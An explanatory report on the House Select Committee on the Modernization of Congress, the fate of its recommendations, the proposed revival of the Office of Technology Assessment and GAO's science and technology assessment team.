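# The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress and science advice for Congress

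## The committee, the problem it saw and how its recommendations take effect

The House Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress was a temporary, bipartisan committee of the US House of Representatives. From January 2019 to the end of 2022 it studied how Congress works and passed 202 recommendations for improving it, on matters including staff pay, wheelchair access to the Capitol and the software in members' offices. A handful concern where lawmakers, few of whom are scientists or engineers, should get expert advice on science and technology. Congress once had an agency for this, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but stopped funding it in 1995.

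Congress convenes a reform committee every 20 or 30 years, according to the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress' *Final Report* (2022). The House created the Select Committee in January 2019, in one of its first votes of the new Congress, and gave it a year. It had six Democrats and six Republicans, whereas an ordinary House committee has more members from the majority party. A recommendation needed two-thirds support, which meant eight votes when all twelve members voted, so neither party could then pass one without at least two votes from the other.

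Derek Kilmer, a Democrat from Washington State, chaired the committee throughout. His vice chair was Tom Graves, a Republican from Georgia, in 2019 and 2020, and then William Timmons, a Republican from South Carolina. The House extended the committee twice, first to the end of 2020 and then by two more years. The committee passed 97 recommendations in its first two years and 105 in the next two. It had no power to write legislation, so others had to act on each recommendation.

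That also meant the work could easily stop when the committee did. At their last meeting, in November 2022, the members asked for a permanent successor, as the congressional newspaper Roll Call reported in *‘Fix Congress’ committee says farewell, but not for long, members hope* (2022). The Committee on House Administration, which oversees the chamber's internal operations, created one in early 2023. This Modernization Subcommittee had two Republicans and two Democrats and was led by Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican. Unlike the Select Committee, it can write bills. In 2025 it became the Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation. Its members explained in *Update on Closed Select Committee Recommendations and New Modernization Initiatives* that the new name showed they meant to go beyond the original list of recommendations.

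### Advice about technology and the technology Congress uses

A technology assessment is a study, written for lawmakers, of what a technology can do, its likely effects and the policy options it raises. An assessment of facial recognition, for instance, might cover how often the software makes mistakes, whom those mistakes hurt, and what options Congress has, including taking no action. Foresight is the systematic study of how trends might unfold over years or decades, done to help prepare decisions. A good foresight study usually describes several possible futures rather than predicting one.

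Congress gets most of its in-house analysis from three nonpartisan support agencies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits and evaluates federal programs. The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, answers questions and writes reports for members and committees. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost.

In *Modernize and Revitalize House Technology*, a chapter of its 2020 report, the Select Committee included the revival of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) among twelve recommendations that mostly concern the House's own computers, vendors and technical support. It wrote that rethinking the OTA and strengthening the House's internal IT office would relieve individual offices of the burden of buying and managing technology. This confuses science advice with IT support. An agency that writes technology assessments does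 not buy software for members' offices, and a well-equipped office can still lack the advice it needs on a subject such as gene editing.

The subjects are linked by the diagnosis that technology changes faster than Congress can adapt to it. The committee borrowed this diagnosis from the political scientists Marci Harris, Claire Abernathy and Kevin Esterling, who call it the "pacing problem" and divide it into external, inter-branch and internal forms.

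The external pacing problem is that Congress struggles to understand and respond to technological change in society at large, so laws and oversight lag behind. Generative AI is the obvious current example. The Modernization Subcommittee writes on its page *Modernization & Innovation* that AI was "barely on the House's radar" during the Select Committee's four years. By August 2026 Congress was still working out how the federal government should regulate it. Norma Torres of California, the Subcommittee's senior Democrat, told Roll Call that "we are all sort of scrambling" to describe government's efforts to keep up (*A forever project*, 2026).

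The inter-branch pacing problem arises when executive agencies adopt new tools and Congress, which oversees them, does not. Federal agencies routinely use electronic discovery software to search and sort large collections of documents. The Select Committee recommended giving the same kind of software to the House committee staff who investigate those agencies. The House Subcommittee on Modernization later helped provide it, partly to correct what its *Modernization Efforts in the U.S. House of Representatives* (2024) describes as an imbalance of resources.

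The internal pacing problem is Congress's failure to use technology well in its daily business. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute writes in *Rep. Stephanie Bice and the Modernization Subcommittee are rolling out AI* (Washington Examiner, 2026) that legislators still had to fill out paper forms to cosponsor bills when Bice took over the Subcommittee in 2023.

Technology assessment and foresight mainly address the external problem, while better House software addresses the inter-branch and internal ones. Progress on software is therefore weak evidence that lawmakers understand technology any better.

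### From recommendation to effect

The House can act alone when it passes a resolution about its own affairs or when its committees and officers issue administrative orders. New funding and changes to statute also require the Senate's approval and normally the president's signature.

On March 10, 2020, the House passed House Resolution 756, which contained 24 of the committee's recommendations. All twelve committee members sponsored it. *Introduction from Chair Derek Kilmer and Vice Chair Tom Graves* calls the committee the first select committee in recent history to see its recommendations turned into action.

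Much of the action consisted of ordering reports. The Committee on House Administration's *Modernization Reports* page holds several of them, including studies of website accessibility, IT modernization and the limit on staff in each office. A report does not always lead to change. For example, under the resolution the House's Chief Administrative Officer (CAO), who runs payroll, purchasing and much of the chamber's technology, examined whether to pay staff twice a month instead of once. A first review in November 2020 led to a fuller study in 2024, which put the cost at between $2 million and $4.8 million, excluding the cost of replacing the payroll system. The change would also have required a new statute. The Subcommittee dropped the proposal and recorded that decision in *Recommendations Closed in the 119th Congress*.

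A House resolution cannot amend federal law, so the committee held back a recommendation on the lobbying disclosure system, which would have required a Senate vote. It also left out the OTA recommendation while outside studies of the issue were under way.

Many recommendations can take effect by administrative order, without a vote on the House floor. The Committee on House Administration can direct the chamber's officers or adopt a committee resolution. At its direction, the Clerk of the House turned the Bulk Data Task Force, which worked on public access to legislative data, into the Congressional Data Task Force, as the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress had recommended. In March 2023, the House Administration committee adopted a resolution revising the formula for members' office budgets, which had not been updated since 1995. Support agencies can also carry out recommendations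 by changing their own products and outreach, within the law and their budgets.

Congress funds itself through an annual legislative branch appropriations bill, which both chambers must pass. In July 2020, House appropriators included a $2 million modernization fund in their version of the bill. The fund became law that December as the Modernization Initiatives Account, which funds projects that the Select Committee had recommended or the House Administration committee approved.

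Congress gave the account $2 million a year for fiscal 2021 and 2022 and $10 million a year for 2023 and 2024. The House Subcommittee on Modernization also lists $10 million for 2025, but it published that figure before Congress had finished the year's appropriations. The account got $4 million for fiscal 2026, and in May 2026 a House appropriations subcommittee approved $4 million for fiscal 2027.

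Once the money is in the account, the Senate has no further part in choosing projects. The CAO or another House office proposes one, the Modernization Subcommittee recommends it, and House appropriators approve the spending. An app to help visitors find their way around the Capitol went through these steps and was approved on May 18, 2026.

People who worked on modernization disagree about how much funding matters. J.D. Rackey, a former Select Committee staff member now at the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, told Roll Call that the greatest constraint is funding, particularly funding for committees and the support agencies. Bice does not think more money is the answer. She sees the difficulty as deciding what is important, finding technology that works on the House network and then carrying the project out. They may both be right about different things. An app is cheap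 and much of the work is choosing the right one, but a body of analysts who write technology assessments costs money every year.

Any change to the US Code has to pass both chambers. House offices help staff repay student loans through a program that the Select Committee wanted to extend to tuition. Congress did this in the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2023, which extended the program to education, professional development and certification. The House Administration committee then had to write regulations, and it had still not approved the final version in December 2024, about two years after the law passed. Other bills have passed only one chamber, including a Subcommittee bill on CRS's access to federal agencies' data, which the House passed by voice vote in 2024.

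Senators therefore have a say in most of the larger options for science advice. GAO and CRS serve both chambers and draw their funds from the same annual bill, and a working OTA would have to do so too.

### One recommendation followed through

Recommendation 95 had an easier path. In September 2020 the Select Committee called for a Congressional Digital Services Task Force. According to the wording quoted in *Written Testimony of Reynold Schweickhardt* (Schweickhardt, 2022), the task force would examine the need for a specialized group of technologists and designers, and the role they would have. The request was modest because it was only for a study. In a 2022 hearing transcript published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the committee's chair described passing the recommendation as a "small win", after which someone had to show that the idea was worthwhile.

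In January 2022 the House's Chief Administrative Officer, Catherine Szpindor, told the Select Committee that she would launch a House Digital Service, according to ITIF (2022), a technology policy think tank. Travis Moore, who founded a fellowship program for technologists in Congress, called the decision "a direct result" of the fellows' work in comments quoted by Government Executive (2022).

Szpindor promised the new team freedom to experiment and build prototypes, according to FedScoop's *House of Representatives to launch new digital services team*. The team was planned to include product managers, user experience designers and software engineers. Federal News Network's *New House Digital Services Office seeks to fill gaps to modernize Congress* reports that some would be new hires and others would come from the US Digital Service, an executive branch team, or from TechCongress, which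 places technologists in Congress for a year.

The service began work in 2022. The Select Committee then recommended an advisory board to help set its priorities, and the House established one in January 2023 with staff from leadership, committee and members' offices. By the end of 2024 the service had released a shared calendar of votes and hearings and a tracker for constituents' flag requests. It was also testing CaseCompass, which lets offices pool anonymized data about the problems constituents bring to them. Another tool warns committee clerks when a planned hearing clashes with others, but the warnings are incomplete because committees do not have to enter their schedules.

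The House Digital Service went from a proposed study to a working team with users in a little over two years, which is quick for congressional reform. The CAO already managed much of the House's technology and could build the service administratively, with money that Congress had appropriated. The service provides tools for running offices, but it does not advise members on how a technology will affect the country or how to legislate about it.

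### What "closed" means

The Modernization Subcommittee sorts the 202 recommendations into eight categories. Five categories count as closed, meaning the House plans no further action through the Subcommittee on the recommendations in them.

| Category | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, implemented | An office has acted on the recommendation and dealt with the problem behind it | Staff can now collect and register cosponsors electronically |
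| Closed, resolved | Some other step dealt with the problem | Offices can already buy tools for surveying constituents about their service |
| Closed, partially implemented | An office has carried out part; the rest is unlikely or no longer necessary | The House never formed a working group on digital infrastructure, but other groups do much of its intended work |
| Closed, in progress with partner office | The responsible office has begun work | The CAO is developing digital signs for hearings |
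| Closed, not implemented | The Select Committee or the Subcommittee judged further action impossible or highly unlikely | The House will not move to twice-monthly pay for now |

The open categories cover recommendations that offices have partly carried out, those the Subcommittee is working on, and those on which nobody has made meaningful progress.

In its final report, the Select Committee claimed to have implemented 65 percent of its recommendations, but that figure includes those only partially implemented. A tally on its website, beside *Read the Modernization Committee's Final Report for the 117th Congress*, counted 45 recommendations (22 percent) as fully implemented and 87 as partially implemented.

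The Subcommittee's totals follow a different rule and include every closed category except "not implemented". On that basis, the Subcommittee counted 113 closed recommendations in December 2024. Two papers from the 2025–2026 Congress give totals of 132, in December 2025, and 136, each leaving out 14 recommendations closed without implementation. *Update on Closed Recommendations and New Initiatives*, which gives the total of 136, is undated, but its footnotes cite pages consulted on December 3, 2025, and it lists four closures missing from the December paper. It is therefore almost certainly the later of the two, probably from early 2026. Differences this small deserve little weight, since the December paper's own breakdown, 43 closures credited to the Select Committee and 92 to the Subcommittee, adds up to 135 rather than 132.

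Both figures are now out of date. In August 2026 Roll Call reported that the Subcommittee counted 152 recommendations as closed, 71 of them fully implemented. *The Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation Seeks Input on the Future* (2026), from the same month, lists 31 as still open. That leaves 19 closed without implementation. Since December 2024 the number closed had risen by 39, but the number fully implemented had risen by only four, from 67 to 71. Most of the recent closures involved accepting partial results, finding that something else had solved the problem, or handing the work to another office.

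Of the 31 open recommendations, 18 belong to other committees or need action by House leadership, and the Subcommittee cannot compel either to act. SoRelle Gaynor, a political scientist and former Select Committee staff member, told Roll Call that Congress no longer has much of a place to take up big questions such as the size of its staff. The Subcommittee spent August 2026 collecting new ideas from inside and outside Congress. It asked each proposer to estimate the cost and say whether the idea would probably be carried out through a law, a House rule or a change of internal policy.

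## Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created OTA because members felt they were judging new technologies on the word of the people who wanted money for them. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that the scientists who testified for a federal program had often thought of it themselves and would spend the funds. In the 1972 House debate on creating OTA, Representative Chuck Mosher said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the experts in the executive agencies. Both remarks appear in the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a history of the agency last updated in 2020.

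### How OTA worked

OTA's basic job under the 1972 law was to give Congress "early indications of the probable beneficial and adverse impacts" of technology. The chair of any committee could request a study, either on the chair's own initiative or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. OTA's board could also order a study, as could OTA's director after consulting the board. An ordinary member of Congress who wanted a study had to persuade one of these people.

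OTA's board consisted of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. OTA's director was a nonvoting member. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate every two years. The board set policy, appointed the director for up to six years and could subpoena witnesses and documents. A separate advisory council consisted of ten outside experts and the heads of GAO and CRS. It reviewed OTA's work when the board asked. Emilio Daddario, who had introduced the first bill to create OTA, later said that Congress had invented the council in a hurry and never properly defined its role.

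For its assessments, OTA put experts and interested parties who disagreed on the same panel. Its staff did the research with much help from contractors, and outside experts reviewed the drafts. The finished report laid out policy options without recommending one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2006 that this suited Congress because many members do not want to be told what to do, but want a trustworthy account of the pros and cons so they can decide for themselves.

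OTA produced about 750 documents in a little over two decades, including full assessments, background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. Its budget grew from $2 million in fiscal 1974 to $21.3 million in fiscal 1995, or about $33.4 million in 2019 dollars.

Congress capped OTA's own employees at 143 from fiscal 1985 to 1995, but federal budget documents show 193 people in fiscal 1992 and 210 in 1993, probably because OTA had started to include contractors in its count. So 143 is the better figure for the agency's size, though its work took closer to 200 people.

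### Why Congress stopped paying for it

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a bad start. By 1977 its founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, and a New York Times columnist had accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking the agency over. Board members had their own aides working inside it. Erica Goldman writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that OTA recovered because the board stepped back from hiring and from choosing panels, and because John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the agency out of partisan fights. OTA refused the Pentagon's 1984 request to withdraw a paper on missile defense. By 1988 the Associated Press was calling OTA a "nonpartisan player" in a headline.

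Congress closed OTA despite that reputation. In 1995 the new Republican majorities wanted smaller government and were cutting the legislative branch's budget. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee in charge of that budget, conceded on the floor that OTA had "done a good job" but argued that GAO, CRS and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work. Representative Amo Houghton proposed a compromise that would have cut 50 of about 190 jobs, reduced OTA's budget from $22 million to $15 million and moved what was left into CRS. Senate appropriators objected that CRS worked very differently and that a merger would harm it. Congress instead gave OTA $3.6 million to close down, and its funding stopped in February 1996.

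The 1972 law that established OTA is still in force. An appropriations act sets what an agency may spend in a given year, but a separate statute usually establishes the agency and its powers. The 1995 spending act mentioned the "abolition" of OTA and provided for the disposal of its records and computers, but it did not repeal the 1972 law.

Congress could therefore restart OTA just by funding it. Because of the language about abolition, the Congressional Research Service suggests that lawmakers might also want to state explicitly that the old law applies. Congressional leaders would then have to appoint a new board. The board would hire a director, who would hire the rest of the staff. Congress revived the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small agency that studies federal procedures, in a similar way. It stopped funding the agency in the same year as OTA and brought it back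 in 2009 with $1.5 million.

### What the Select Committee asked for

More than 30 lawmakers brought ideas to the Select Committee's first hearing, on March 12, 2019. According to Nextgov's *Lawmakers look to modernize Congress* (2019), reviving OTA was not a high priority for them.

Suzan DelBene, a Washington Democrat and former technology executive, raised OTA again at a March 27 hearing that was mainly about past reforms of Congress. Molly Reynolds of the Brookings Institution testified there about the history of congressional staffing, which *Reforming Congress* (Reynolds 2019) sets out. She told DelBene that the interest in OTA reflected "a real need" for scientific and technological expertise, but added that Congress had many ways to meet it. Rodney Davis, an Illinois Republican, thought Congress already studied a lot but did too little about the findings. Zoe Lofgren, a California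 Democrat, said the most the House could pay a computer expert was what an entry-level programmer earned in her Silicon Valley district.

Members agreed that Congress was short of expertise, but Federal News Network's *Congress ‘lacks sufficient capacity’ to oversee tech issues* reported that they had not agreed on reviving OTA as the solution. GAO was already an alternative, and it planned to expand its new science and technology team from 70 people to 140.

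In May 2019, Vic Fazio, a former Democratic congressman from California, urged the committee to bring OTA back in a form more responsive to each congressional committee's needs. On July 25, the members unanimously approved a package of recommendations that included an "improved" OTA. The OTA recommendation, quoted in FedScoop's *Resurrection of congressional tech office gets another stamp of approval*, has five clauses, and only the fourth is close to what OTA used to do.

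| What the committee wanted the new office to do | What the old OTA did |
|---|---|
| "study and recommend emerging technologies" | Studied the effects of technologies and set out policy options without recommending one |
| "provide nonpartisan information and policy analysis to Member offices" | Worked mainly for committees, whose chairs could request studies |
| "support legislative branch agencies in their examination of new technologies" | Received help from those agencies: the law required GAO to provide services and allowed CRS to do so |
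| "focus on general oversight and policy" | Informed decisions about technologies the government might fund, manage or regulate |
| "facilitate peer reviews of potential new technologies" | Asked outside experts to review its reports, not the technologies themselves |

In its 2020 report, House Report 116-562, the Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress seems to have confused the old OTA with a different institution. It described OTA as having a narrow mandate to advise Congress on procurement, security and technology, and credited it with helping Congress work out which technology updates were necessary and which would waste money. But the duties listed in the 1972 law concern the effects of technology on the country, not what Congress buys for itself.

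The same report does propose a new name, the "Congressional Technology and Innovation Lab". The Lab would have employed nonpartisan experts, visiting professors and graduate students to study and test new technologies without waiting for instructions. The committee presented this independence as an improvement on OTA, although OTA's board and director could also start studies themselves. The Lab would have shared its results with members' offices through the Chief Administrative Officer and House Information Resources, the House's IT office. In a separate recommendation, the committee listed "the new OTA" among the bodies that should help plan the IT office's reform.

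This again confuses science advice with IT support, this time in the design of an agency. One body could in principle do both jobs, but it would need two kinds of staff, since someone who can choose a good video-meeting system for the House won't necessarily understand fusion energy. Urgent requests from members' offices would also tend to displace long studies.

The Lab would also have conflicted with the 1972 law, which forbids OTA to operate laboratories, pilot plants or test facilities. Congress could have revived the old agency with an appropriation, but both chambers would have had to amend the statute to let the office run its own tests.

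### What happened to the recommendation

When the committee voted, the House's legislative branch bill for fiscal 2020 already contained $6 million for OTA, less than a fifth of the office's last full budget after adjusting for inflation. Mark Takano, the California Democrat who has led the effort to revive OTA, told FedScoop that he was working with Republican senators, including Thom Tillis of North Carolina, to get the money into law. The final act for that year included no money for the office.

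The next opportunity to revive OTA was House Resolution 756, in March 2020. The resolution included nine of the ten technology recommendations that the Select Committee had approved the previous July. The full text, in the Congressional Record's *Moving Our Democracy and Congressional Operations Towards Modernization Resolution* (2020), confirms that it left out the one on OTA. The technology part has eight sections, on matters such as the House's IT office, outside vendors, bulk purchasing and fact sheets from CRS. The first section covers two recommendations and the others cover one each, for a total of nine.

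The committee was waiting for outside studies, but the one Congress had ordered from the National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA) had already come out five months earlier, and its panel had not evaluated whether to revive OTA. Leaving out the recommendation probably made little practical difference, since a House resolution could at most have expressed support or ordered another study.

Later in 2020 the Select Committee also recommended increasing policy staff for committees, support organizations and "a restored" OTA. The House Subcommittee on Modernization and Innovation did not include the July 2019 recommendation among those it closed in 2025. Congress has not carried out that recommendation, and OTA still has no money, board or staff.

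In September 2019, Takano and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill to rewrite the law governing OTA and rename it the Congressional Office of Technology. Tillis and Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, joined them from the Senate (Martin, 2019, *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Revive, Improve Office of Technology Assessment*). The American Institute of Physics' summary, *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act*, lists the main changes. Any member of Congress could request an assessment, the office would work faster and avoid duplicating GAO and CRS, all final assessments would be public, and some staff would rotate in from outside.

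Takano introduced the bill in the House three times, and each time it died after referral to the Committee on House Administration. It also had fewer sponsors each time. The first version had 51 Democrats and one Republican, according to the bill tracker LegiScan's *Office of Technology Assessment Improvement and Enhancement Act* (2019). The second had 32 sponsors (LegiScan, 2022) and the third had 11 (LegiScan, 2023), all of them Democrats. The 2023 version had a Senate companion with one Republican cosponsor (AIP, 2023).

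Takano introduced the fourth version, H.R. 10946, on October 29, 2026. This time his cosponsors included a Republican, Jay Obernolte of California, along with Foster and two other Democrats, Sean Casten of Illinois and Don Beyer of Virginia. A good reason for the bill is that even technically minded members are laymen on most of what they vote on. In the sponsors' announcement, U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), Casten said he trusts himself to evaluate energy technologies but cannot claim the same expertise in cybersecurity or gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population.

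The new office would have to answer questions within two weeks, according to *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026). It would also report on scientific and technological trends of national importance and coordinate its work with GAO and CRS. Scientists and engineers on leave from universities, companies or research groups could join its staff for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding, though supporters most recently requested $6 million.

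When Takano introduced the bill, Congress had about two months left to pass it. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a hearing or a vote. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Duplication, delay and bias

Packard argued in 1995 that OTA duplicated the work of other organizations. The argument was fairly weak then. GAO was mostly an organization of auditors, as Senator Daniel Inouye pointed out, and CRS was busy answering members' requests. The National Academies usually bring experts together to agree on a recommendation, while OTA gave Congress a list of options. The argument is stronger now because GAO has published technology assessments since 2002 and has had a dedicated team, Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA), since 2019. The coordination required by H.R.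 10946 might prevent two offices from writing the same report, but supporters of a new OTA still have to explain what it would do that an expanded STAA could not.

Critics were right that OTA was slow. Its reports generally took 18 months or longer. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House Science Committee, wrote in 2001 that they often arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA's defenders reply that it also gave briefings, testimony and informal advice while studies were in progress. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, said in 2006 that many of the reports were still useful. That later usefulness didn't help committees that had to vote before the reports came out.

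Faster work has drawbacks too. In OTA's early years some critics complained that it produced too many short analyses, and later critics that it spent too much time on long-range studies. H.R. 10946 would shift the balance back toward short analyses. Its staffing plan would add to that shift, because a scientist who can stay for only a year would have to leave before finishing the kind of assessment OTA used to produce.

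The evidence of bias centers on the missile defense paper that the Pentagon wanted withdrawn. The paper was about President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a proposed shield against ballistic missiles. In a 1984 publication, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, charged that at least one OTA division had put discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis. Three analysts whom Gibbons had asked to review the paper told him not to withdraw it, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defense. Decades later, Holt took the view that OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed. Heritage's complaint was less sweeping than that of Senator Jesse Helms, who called most of OTA's reports useless or irrelevant. In the same publication, Heritage judged OTA's quality control to be as careful as GAO's.

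OTA's structure made suspicions of partisan bias likely, however good its work was. Committee chairs come from the majority party, and Democrats controlled the House from OTA's creation until its last year, so every request from a House chair in that period came from a Democrat. A board split evenly between the parties could only partly offset this. Letting any member request a study, as in the 2019 bill, would help, but the office would then need an accepted way to choose among requests from 535 members.

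Richard Sclove argued in a study for the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars that framing any assessment involves value judgments, so claiming pure objectivity is misleading. He proposed involving ordinary citizens in the assessments, as several European parliamentary offices do.

### The problem of demand

Goldman, of the Federation of American Scientists, supports a revival but thinks the usual arguments miss why OTA closed. In her view, both parties trusted it, but too few members ever used it. She draws on research by David Cash, William Clark and colleagues at Harvard, who found that advice affects decisions only when it is credible, legitimate and salient, meaning relevant to what the decision-maker needs at that moment. By her account, OTA's advice was credible and legitimate but never salient.

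This fits the way Congress designed the agency. Most members could not request a study, and critics said at the time that OTA answered mainly to its twelve-member board. It also helps explain how Packard could praise OTA's work and support closing it in the same speech. It is harder to show that low demand caused the closure, since the new majority was looking for cuts and might have cut a more popular agency too, but an agency with few regular users has few people to defend it against cuts.

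Demand for a revival has also looked weak. OTA was not a priority for the lawmakers who testified in March 2019, and the number of House sponsors fell from 52 to 11 over the next four years. AI may be changing that, and Obernolte's support is a good sign, but the 2019 bill also had one Republican sponsor.

Goldman wants a new office to build trust and demand from the start, but the Harvard research suggests that would be hard. Cash and his colleagues found that most attempts to strengthen one of the three qualities weaken the others. OTA became trusted after members of Congress stepped back from its work, but an office that wants more users has to stay close to them. Two-week answers would probably attract members who never opened an OTA report, but two weeks is too short for the panels and outside reviews that earned OTA its reputation. A new office could handle quick answers and full assessments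 separately. It would need enough permanent staff for both, and H.R. 10946 does not specify how Congress would pay them.

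## Expanding technology assessment at the Government Accountability Office

GAO carried out its first technology assessment in 2002, as a pilot, and began to fill part of the gap that OTA had left. Congress kept asking it to do more, but the work grew slowly. The Congressional Research Service counted 16 GAO assessments published by the end of 2019, or fewer than one a year.

The push for a dedicated team came from appropriators. In the conference report on the fiscal 2019 legislative branch bill, House and Senate negotiators encouraged GAO to create a new office for science and technology and to report back on its plans, according to the Benton Institute's *GAO Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics Team*. GAO opened STAA in January 2019 and sent appropriators its plan in March. The House created the Select Committee in the same month that STAA opened, and STAA was already at work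 before the committee made any recommendations.

STAA's job was wider than OTA's. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What to Expect from GAO’s New Science and Tech Team* lists four areas of work: technology assessments and technical help for members, audits of federal science programs, guidance on the cost and readiness of engineering projects, and a lab for new audit methods.

### How GAO produces an assessment

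A committee can request an assessment, or Congress can require one in a law or a committee report. GAO calls these requirements mandates and gives them top priority. It also starts many technology assessments itself, to anticipate what several committees will need. For example, it wrote its 2023 assessment of fusion energy for four committees and another eight members who had expressed interest.

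GAO has less room to start its own assessments than OTA's board and director had. Its acting head, Orice Williams Brown, says in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) that requests and mandates take up at least 95 percent of GAO's resources. Assessments it starts itself have to compete for the rest.

STAA's scientists and engineers work with policy analysts and often with GAO's other teams. They also consult experts outside the agency. GAO (2022) counted 280 who had contributed to 19 assessments, or about 15 per assessment. GAO also asks outside experts and the federal agencies concerned to comment on drafts.

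The published report explains how the technology works, what it might do and what obstacles it faces. Like OTA's reports, it then sets out policy options without choosing one. An assessment of AI in natural hazard modeling, for instance, found that machine learning could improve and speed up forecasts of storms, floods and wildfires, but that gaps in the data could make the forecasts less accurate in rural areas. One of its five policy options was to close those gaps.

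STAA also has faster ways to help Congress. The figures below come from GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) and run to February 2025, except those for consultations.

| Product | What it is | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Technology assessment | In-depth study with policy options | 32 since 2019 |
| Science & Tech Spotlight | Two-page summary, usually ready in three months | 53 since 2019 |
| Audit | Evaluation of a federal science or technology program, with recommendations | 67 since 2019 |
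| Technical consultation | Informal help, sometimes within 24 hours | More than 90 in 2024 |

A Spotlight can only introduce a subject. The one on deepfakes warned that detection tools had limited effectiveness in real-world conditions, and that identifying a fake might not stop it from spreading. The consultations are closer to the two-week answers that H.R. 10946 would require from a new OTA. In 2023 and 2024, GAO's experts commented on 17 draft bills. In one case they advised committee staff for six months before the committee took up several AI bills, sometimes answering questions within a day.

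GAO already does some of what the Select Committee wanted from its proposed Congressional Technology and Innovation Lab. STAA's Innovation Lab has 15 staff, who build data tools and help with reports on AI. GAO can also pay for tests. For one audit, it bought 12 prenatal supplements and sent them to an accredited laboratory, which found that 11 did not fully match their labels.

### Staff and output

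STAA had 49 people in 2019. GAO planned to reach 70 later that year, according to its *Building Capacity in Science & Technology* (2019), and by December it was aiming for 140 over the next several years (GAO, 2019). The team grew quickly but fell behind schedule. GAO's *September 2022 Update* (2022) lists 116 staff for 2021 and forecasts 149 for September 2022, but the team had only 129 in July 2022.

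In March 2025 GAO projected that STAA would have 175 people that year, but it may not have reached that number. In June 2025 Gene Dodaro, then the comptroller general (the head of GAO), said that GAO's science and technology capacity had tripled since 2019, which would mean about 150 people. GAO as a whole was losing staff by then.

Either number makes STAA about as large as OTA was, but OTA's staff did not have to audit federal programs as well.

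STAA published a little over five assessments a year from 2019 to early 2025, a much faster pace than GAO's earlier one. In April 2026 Brown listed 44 titles since 2019, but some were studies still under way, such as those on hydrogen energy and water quality sensors.

### Foresight

GAO's Center for Strategic Foresight, which is separate from STAA, draws on outside experts to study trends that could affect government as a whole. GAO's strategic plan includes 12 papers on such trends, according to GAO's *Science, Technology, and Cybersecurity*.

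STAA has its own series on technologies that could have large long-term effects. The first paper, in November 2024, covered gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. The second, in April 2026, covered brain implants that enhance human abilities, general-purpose robots and ways to deal with debris in orbit.

The Select Committee had little to do with GAO's new foresight series. Its July 2019 proposal for an improved OTA included studies of emerging technologies but did not mention foresight, and neither did its two recommendations to GAO on unimplemented advice. NAPA's influence is clearer. In 2019 it listed horizon scanning, the search for early signs of important change, among the gaps in Congress's support, and GAO presents the series as part of its response.

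### The case for GAO and the case against

GAO's biggest advantage is that it already exists, so Congress doesn't have to appoint a board, find a director or wait for new staff to learn what committees need. GAO also has a legal right to most federal agencies' records, and its auditors follow the same programs for years. That helps when a question involves both science and an agency's spending. For example, GAO's scientists and policy experts have worked together for years on the treatment of radioactive waste at the Hanford site in Washington State, and GAO credits the resulting recommendations with $13 billion in financial benefits.

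NAPA advised Congress to build on this base, and GAO said in 2025 that it had "substantially closed" the gaps NAPA had found. GAO based this judgment of its own work mostly on counts of reports, meetings and consultations, which measure STAA's activity but not how often its work changed a bill or a vote. The counts also suggest that many offices still don't use STAA. From April 2024 to early 2025, GAO held ten science events for congressional staff in a House office building. People from 14 committees and the offices of 50 of Congress's more than 500 members attended.

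The main objection to expanding technology assessment at GAO is that GAO is an audit agency. Auditors compare what a program did with what it was supposed to do, and they need documents to support each finding. Technology assessors have to give useful advice about effects that may not have happened yet, when the evidence is thin and experts disagree. People trained as auditors might write assessments that are accurate but too cautious to help Congress make decisions.

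GAO recognized early on that the two kinds of work differ. According to the Benton Institute, it planned to develop separate methods and standards for technology assessments and to assign staff whose main job would be to write them. It also published a handbook on how to design them. A member of the GAO team defended its record in The Hill, citing training on AI oversight for more than 500 congressional staff and a framework, included in White House guidance, for holding agencies accountable for their use of AI. These are good evidence of expertise but weaker evidence against the charge that GAO is too cautious, because its auditors use the framework to check agencies.

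Another objection is that STAA has little independence. It has no budget line or special hiring powers. Congress gives GAO one sum for salaries and expenses, and the comptroller general decides how much of it STAA gets. STAA also has no board of lawmakers like OTA's. Its Polaris Council, which first met in 2020, consists of outside advisers.

GAO can reply that it has managed well without these things. By early 2025 STAA had recruited 42 people with PhDs, and GAO said it had responded to every congressional request on science and technology. Not having a board also has advantages, because OTA's board caused trouble in its early years. But a board gives some lawmakers a reason to defend an office when money is short, and nobody in Congress has that role for STAA.

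### What the Select Committee asked of GAO

The Select Committee's recommendations 136 and 137 are about GAO's audits. The audits usually end with recommendations to federal agencies, which often take years to act on them or never do. By early 2025, STAA's audits had produced 210 recommendations, of which agencies had accepted 194 and carried out 94.

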